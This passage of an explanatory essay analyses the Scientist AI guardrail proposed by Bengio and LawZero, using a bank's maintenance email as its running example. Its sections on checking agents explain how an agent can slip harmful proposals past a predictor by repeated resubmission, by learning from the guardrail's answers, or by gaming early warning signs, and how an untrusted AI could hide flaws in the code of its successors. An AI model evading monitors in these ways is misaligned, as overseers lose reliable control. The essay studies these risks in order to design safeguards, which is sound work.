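All these forecasts use the past to predict the future, and the Scientist AI design makes this a formal requirement. Every statement about the future must share its causal mechanism (the rule that determines whether it is true) with some statement about the past. Bengio and colleagues justify this on the grounds that causal laws, like the laws of physics, do not change over time. More data may change the predictor's estimate of which mechanism is correct, but the mechanism itself stays the same.

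Economists have a reason to doubt this for human behaviour. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people change their behaviour when they understand the new policy. For example, a government might notice that unemployment was low in years of high inflation and try to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. Once workers expect prices to rise, they ask for higher wages, and the old relationship disappears.

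The bank could run into the same problem. Suppose it is in serious financial trouble in 1% of weeks. Until now, it has limited withdrawals only for maintenance, in 5% of weeks whether or not it was in trouble. Customers ignored notices of these limits because the limits were unrelated to the bank's health. The bank then announces that it will also limit withdrawals whenever it is in trouble. After a notice, each customer withdraws if the chance that the bank is in trouble is above 10%.

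| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a notice in a healthy week | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a notice in a troubled week | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of trouble, given a notice | 1% | 17% |
| What customers do after a notice | Nothing | Withdraw |

The rule "customers ignore notices" fits every past record but fails the first time the bank uses the new policy. The deeper rule, "customers withdraw if they think the chance of trouble is above 10%", holds under both policies and predicts the change. This is the natural way to defend the design against Lucas's argument. If the mechanisms in the world model describe what people believe and want, rather than what they did in the past, a new policy changes the inputs to a mechanism but not the mechanism itself. Lucas's argument was itself a reason to look for such deeper relationships.

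The reply is sound, but the bank's records cannot establish the 10% figure. They show only that customers tolerate a 1% chance of trouble. A cutoff of 20% fits the records equally well and implies that nobody will withdraw under the new policy. If the predictor assumed that all customers share one cutoff, equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 50%, it would put the chance of a run after the next notice at about 32%. That estimate is reasonable given the limited evidence, and the scaffold would block the notice at any sensible threshold.

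The shared-mechanism requirement ensures that the same function applies in the future, but past data may not show how that function behaves on the inputs that now matter. The preference for short theories could make this worse. "Customers ignore notices" is shorter than a theory about beliefs and cutoffs, so it starts with a higher prior, and the bank's own records never contradict it. The longer theory can become more probable only if the predictor also learns from other cases where people's expectations changed, such as other banks that altered their policies.

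Predictive success alone is weak evidence that a network has found a deeper mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and Liu and Ding's tests are consistent with that criticism. Vivalt's results are better evidence that something useful carries over to new interventions. But most trials change conditions for a limited group while the rest of society stays the same. Applying the same intervention to everyone could shift expectations in ways the trial never measured.

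Events without precedent are even harder to predict. Suppose many customers let AI assistants manage their savings, and the assistants read the bank's email and move the money within seconds. Records of how human customers behaved are of little use for predicting how these assistants will respond. The assistants and the customers both obey the same laws of physics, which satisfies the requirement, but nobody can forecast a bank run from physics. The predictor needs a description of the situation that still holds after the change and is simple enough to compute with and learn from data. Such a description may not exist for every question.

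Even if there are no past bank runs by AI assistants to learn from, a predictor could divide such an event into parts that do have precedents. It could estimate how many customers use assistants, how similar the assistants' instructions are and how quickly the central bank can lend. The prediction could still be wrong if the Explainer, the network that proposes explanations, leaves out a part that matters. For such questions, high uncertainty is often the most useful thing the predictor can report, because it leads the scaffold to choose a cautious default or ask a person.

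### Whether people would call it harm

Two customers can agree on everything the email caused and still disagree about whether the bank wronged them, and more data about withdrawals will not settle the question. One thinks the bank owed its customers a warning, while the other thinks it frightened people to save itself some trouble.

The Scientist AI design handles such disagreement by recording who said what, the same format it uses for other claims. "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false even if, as some views of ethics hold, "torture is wrong" is neither. Bengio and colleagues treat expressions of taste, such as "red is the best color", the same way. The predictor can then learn from what people say about right and wrong without its designers having to settle what moral language means.

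This allows it to forecast moral reactions as facts about people. The bank could ask for the probability that over 10% of customers will say in a survey next month that the email harmed them, or that an ombudsman will uphold a complaint. It could also ask how the answers would change if customers knew why the maintenance was necessary. Testers can compare these forecasts with what happens. Centaur predicted people's choices well in a moral decision-making experiment outside its training data, which is some evidence that the task is feasible. The blind spots around gender, ethnicity and norms are a concern, because people's moral views often differ most on those subjects.

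What people say is only evidence of what they want. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the only data available about what people want, and about psychology and society generally, are usually people's statements, which often contradict each other. A customer might say in a survey that the email was fine but quietly open an account elsewhere. The predictor would have to infer the customer's real attitude from both the answer and the action.

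A forecast of moral reactions does not determine which reactions should count. Suppose 10% of customers live from one payday to the next, and 80% of them would object to the withdrawal limit. Only 15% of the others would object, so the total is 21.5% of customers. The email passes easily if H is "most customers object", but almost certainly fails if H is "most members of any large group object". The predictor can supply all these figures, but choosing between the two versions of H is a judgment about fairness, which Bengio and colleagues leave to people.

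A bank might try to avoid that choice by asking for the probability that "sending this email is wrong". The design may well return a number, because the Explainer has to consider "x is true" whenever someone claims x. But Bengio and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the predictor will converge on moral truth, even if such truth exists, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims with definite truth values. The number might reflect little more than which moral views are common in the training data. Asking what named groups would say is safer, because that question has an answer someone can check.

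### Slow and spread-out harms

Current predictors have almost no track record of forecasting outcomes such as dependence on AI, loss of trust and concentration of power. Unlike a bank run, which happens within a week and shows up in a database, these outcomes may take years, and people can disagree about whether they have happened at all.

Suppose the bank's agent also answers customers' questions about money, and the bank worries that they will lose the ability to manage without it. The bank has to decide what counts as dependence. It could count customers who use the agent every day, which is easy to measure but includes people who just find it convenient. Counting customers who can no longer judge a loan offer by themselves is closer to the concern, but the bank would have to test them, and some could not do this before they used the agent.

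Bengio and colleagues class people's thoughts, beliefs and intentions as unobservable, and trust belongs in the same category. The predictor can only infer how likely such things are. They point out that the statement "given the data, the probability of this is below 5%" is still either true or false, because the data and the rules of probability determine it. In principle, training can therefore move the predictor toward the right probability even for something nobody can observe. But if the data were misleading, no later observation would reveal it.

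Designers can use an early sign of a slow harm in place of the harm itself. For dependence, they could measure after three months how often customers make a decision without asking the agent. Experiments can help designers choose such signs. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, which reported that AI systems that flatter their users promote dependence. But using a sign at three months to predict harm at ten years is itself a forecast about people, with few precedents. An agent that pursues its own goals might also make the sign look good while the harm continues, for example by asking customers to confirm decisions it has already made for them.

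Concentration of power is easier to express in numbers. H could be that one company controls over 30% of the world's computing power by 2035. A predictor would have to forecast what competitors, regulators and voters do over many years, and each of them may change course once the trend becomes visible, as Lucas would expect. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between an AI system that brings about such a concentration by misleading the people who evaluate it and one that does so by accumulating resources without deceiving anyone. The second is harder to recognise as harm as it happens, because each step may be a lawful purchase or a popular product. A limit of 30% also does not distinguish a company that grew because people liked its products from one that seized control, so people still have to decide whether the difference matters.

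Some harms are spread over many organisations as well as over time. Suppose 1,000 banks let agents write slightly alarming emails because these get more attention. Together, the emails raise from 10% to 60% the probability that most people will stop believing messages from banks within ten years. In log-odds, this is an increase of about 2.6, well above a limit of 1. But if the banks contribute equally, each accounts for only about 0.0026. Every email passes the guardrail's check on single actions, and each bank's whole deployment stays far below the limit.

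Each bank's predictor could correctly forecast that its own bank's emails will make almost no difference, even though the emails from all the banks together cause harm. To prevent that harm, someone would have to set a combined limit and divide it among the banks, as regulators do with pollution permits, and each guardrail would have to enforce its bank's share.

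## Checking an agent that is as capable as the predictor

When a bank tests its predictor on old emails, it measures the predictor's accuracy on emails by people who weren't thinking about how they would be rated. An agent that needs approval to finish its task may keep revising an email until the predictor gives it a low enough risk rating to pass. Some of the emails that reach customers will then have passed because the predictor underestimated their risk.

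### Selection of underestimated risks

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that plan with a learned world model. A search for the best action tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In the paper's example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may not have time to stop. The paper concludes that accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe to use.

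Suppose a predictor wrongly rates 1% of harmful proposals as safe. In a test with 10,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, it would make one such mistake. If it also raised no false alarms, it would be right 99.99% of the time. But if an agent makes 100 harmful proposals and the predictor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This can happen without the agent intending any harm, if it keeps proposing versions of a harmful plan because each block leaves its task unfinished.

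Changing the assumptions changes the result a lot:

| Situation | Chance that at least one harmful proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 100 independent proposals | 63% |
| The scaffold allows only 5 proposals | 4.9% |
| 10 plans with 10 wordings each, where the predictor rates all wordings of a plan alike | 9.6% |
| 100 independent proposals, where an uncertainty margin stops 9 in 10 of the mistakes | 9.5% |
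| 5 proposals and the same margin | 0.5% |

Limiting the number of proposals helps most, but a limit on each task does not cap the total across tasks. If the agent makes 5 harmful proposals in each of 200 tasks, at least one is almost certain to pass if there is no margin, and there is still a 63% chance of this with the margin. The bank should therefore count blocked proposals across all tasks and copies of the agent, and have a person investigate when there are too many. The predictor can also use repeated blocks as evidence about the agent when judging its next proposal.

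On average, the predictor misjudges one proposal in 100, whether or not its errors are independent. Shared errors make it less likely that any harmful proposal passes, but when one does, more of the others pass too. In the case with ten plans, usually none passes, but if one wording passes, the other nine would too. The same plan might also pass at every other bank that uses this predictor.

An uncertainty margin depends on the predictor's estimates of its own error. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a method for training such estimates, and that LawZero's mathematical guarantees do not depend on them. But the estimates also come from a neural network, so selection will favour proposals on which the network is wrongly confident. If the margin stopped half of the mistakes instead of nine in ten, the chance that at least one of 100 proposals passes would be 39%. A wider margin would stop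 more mistakes, but it would also block more harmless actions.

An agent that learns from having its actions blocked could be better at evading the predictor than these figures suggest. Bengio said in the interview that a separately trained agent might find a loophole if its training included the guardrail's past answers. Developers therefore have good reason to keep those answers out of the agent's training. They also have to decide how much to tell the agent about why an action was blocked, because an explanation that helps it find an acceptable alternative also gives it information about the predictor.

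Selection would not cause this problem if the predictor returned exact Bayesian posteriors. An exact posterior accounts for all the predictor's evidence, so if the prior is sound, the action with the lowest of 100 ratings is on average as safe as its rating indicates. The problem arises because selection favors actions that the trained network rates lower than the exact posterior would. More computation should therefore help, unless the agent has information that the predictor lacks.

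### Whether the predictor has to match the agent

When LawZero launched in June 2025, Bengio said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. He and his colleagues had required this in their paper that February, so that an agent could not easily get around the guardrail. By the 2026 interview, he expected a specialised guardrail to need less computing power than an agent, and he agreed with Wiblin that even a much less intelligent predictor would be useful as an independent judge. These statements are compatible if the predictor has to match the agent only in forecasting harm.

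One argument for using a weaker predictor is that judging an action is easier than finding it. The bank's agent may have to compare thousands of versions of a reassuring email, while the predictor only has to judge the one the agent proposes. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue in their 2024 paper that nobody can test an AI system on every possible input, but judging the safety of its answer to one specific question is more likely to be feasible.

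The argument works well for a sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check against the rules. No such rules exist for an email's effect on customers, and predicting that effect is just as hard whoever wrote the email. The predictor doesn't have to search for an action, but it still has to forecast the action's effects. Judging an action is easiest when the danger is clear from the action itself, as with a command that deletes all backups, but a reactive guardrail can often catch those actions too.

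Checking an agent's output can also be harder than producing it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering the primes from the product is far harder. Similarly, an agent that writes a long program may have information about what one obscure part does, while the predictor has to work this out from the code.

The agent may also have seen evidence that the predictor has not. Suppose the bank's support inbox shows which of the three theories about customers is right, and only the agent has read it. The predictor gives the rumour theory its usual 2% probability and puts the risk at 0.0145. It also assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that the agent is trying to cause a run and would propose the email only if the rumour theory were right.

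The proposal barely changes the predictor's estimate. It is evidence for the rumour theory, but it is also evidence that the agent is harmless, because the rumour theory is usually wrong and an agent trying to cause a run would therefore rarely propose the email. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the rumour theory's weight rises only to 2.1% and the risk to 1.51%, and a bank with a 5% threshold sends the email. If the agent is trying to cause a run, the true risk is 60%. A more intelligent predictor with the same evidence would have made the same mistake, because the calculation is correct given that evidence.

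The scaffold can fix this by sending the predictor everything the agent has read. Given the inbox, the predictor would estimate the risk at 0.6, and the scaffold would block the email. This increases token use, and resending the agent's history accounted for a large part of the extra tokens that Zhao and colleagues measured. It also can't transfer what the agent learned in training. The predictor therefore needs at least as much information as the agent about whatever could cause the harm, which seems the most defensible version of Bengio's requirement.

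Caution can partly compensate for a less capable predictor. If the predictor detects that it does not understand a proposal, the scaffold can block the action or ask a person, giving up useful work to preserve safety. This depends on the predictor detecting its own lack of understanding. As agents improve, an unchanged predictor would also understand fewer of their proposals, so the scaffold would block more of them.

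Matching the agent's capability by training the predictor on the same data creates another problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model is useful as an evaluator only if it is independent enough of the system it evaluates, and that shared data can make both fail together. A Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as the agent. If that text contains little about a certain kind of bank run, the agent might propose a dangerous email by mistake, and the predictor might approve it for the same reason. The predictor could then miss far more than 1% of the agent's honest mistakes.

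### Training cost and delay

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. The design changes only the training objective and how the data are presented. It can use the same raw text, network architectures and basic optimisation method, so it would benefit from companies' work on memory and continual learning. Bengio considers the training closer to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, than to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is harder to get right.

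Preparing the data should not require people to check individual statements. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers can decide database by database which sources count as verified. But nobody has yet rewritten the data or trained an Explainer at the scale of a leading model, so the claim of similar cost is still a prediction.

Bengio also expects the method to produce more capable models, because they would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this because AI companies would then have a reason to invest in the method. Bengio answered that the companies did not really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics has been public since July, so only the second explanation is still very convincing.

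Checks also delay the agent. Suppose a slow check takes the predictor 30 seconds, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one after another. Running the slow check on every action would add more than 8 hours, while running it on only the 10 actions that are hardest to undo would add 5 minutes. The rule for choosing those actions should be simple, such as checking every message to more than 1,000 customers. If another neural network chose them, the agent could benefit from that network's mistakes as well as the predictor's.

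### Whether it can arrive in time

Bengio responds to the worry that Scientist AI will come too late by aiming to have something useful ready at every stage, which the 2025 paper calls "anytime preparedness". A guardrail adapted from an existing model would come before one trained from scratch. Bengio thinks an early guardrail would reduce the risks somewhat and so give LawZero more time to turn the predictor into an agent, as it wants to do. Building that agent might take years rather than months.

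Bengio thinks the early version would probably be fine without the mathematical guarantees, but the case for using it would then depend on tests. These would have to include capable agents that make repeated proposals, because a test on recorded actions leaves out the effects of selecting among proposals.

Wiblin gave a reason why many safety researchers work on improving current methods instead. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%, and fixing the worst problems with current models would cut it to 10%. Those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, while an approach that eliminated the rest would remove only 10. Bengio replied that people can do both kinds of work, and that developing his approach would cost a fraction of what companies spend now. Wiblin's comparison also assumes the fixes will work. If they fail against more capable agents, a different approach would have much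 more risk left to remove.

The objection that LawZero will be outspent is harder to answer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the lab started with enough money for about 18 months. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. Bengio expected to have hundreds of millions soon, but called even that "peanuts" compared with the resources of the leading AI companies. In July, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and testing core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

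The government funding announced in September is much larger. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros (over 160 million Canadian dollars), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Wiblin had compared LawZero with organisations that have 100 billion US dollars, and the new funding is less than 0.3% of that.

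Bengio thought hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. LawZero can therefore probably afford to test whether the method works. It would need a company or several governments to pay for the training that keeps a predictor as knowledgeable as the best agents.

### First uses and reasons to adopt it

Bengio expects the earliest versions to be used in fields where mistakes do serious damage. He agreed with Wiblin's examples of banking and the military, where many organisations hesitate to use agents because the agents are unreliable. The best early uses are probably slow, rare and important actions that have a safe default, and where people can check afterwards whether the harm occurred. The maintenance email meets most of these conditions. It can wait an hour for a slow answer and a person's review, and the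 bank will know within a week whether a run has followed. Military decisions are less suitable if they have to be made in seconds, or if an enemy is trying to mislead both the agent and the predictor.

Checking the work of AI agents that design new AI systems is one of the most important uses of a predictor, and may also be one of the hardest. Bengio's main request to AI companies is that they not let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI, because it could hide flaws in code too complicated for people to read. The agents writing that code would be very capable, and might understand it better than the predictor does. The predictor would also have few past cases to learn from.

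Who pays for the harm partly determines whether a developer gains from adopting the check. Suppose a run would again cost the bank 100 million dollars and other people 400 million, and the check lowers the yearly chance of a run from 3% to 1%. The bank saves 2 million dollars a year on average, and everyone together saves 10 million. If the check costs the bank 3 million a year in computing, delays and blocked work, the bank loses 1 million by adopting it, while society as a whole gains 7 million. If the bank had to compensate the others, it would adopt the check. The same reasoning applies to the company that develops the agent. Bengio mentions legal liability as one way governments can make investments in safety profitable.

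A developer could also gain customers who would not otherwise trust an agent with important work. Bengio expects reliability to become a crucial selling point as agents spread. He called safety "itself a core capability" in a September statement quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This incentive is strongest when customers, such as banks, bear much of the damage an agent causes, and weaker when the harm falls mostly on other people.

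Competition discourages developers from adopting guardrails, because a developer that accepts delays and blocked tasks may lose business to rivals that don't. A guardrail is still easier to adopt than a new kind of model, since a company can add it without rebuilding its existing systems. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind its rivals might have more reason to bet on a different method, and Bengio found this plausible.

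Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems. He argues that its members could benefit from safer AI at home and use the technology as a bargaining chip with more powerful countries. He also thinks governments could more easily require proof of safety if someone had shown that a system can be both safe and competitive. A legal requirement would reduce the disadvantage of adopting the check first, because rivals in the same market would face similar burdens.
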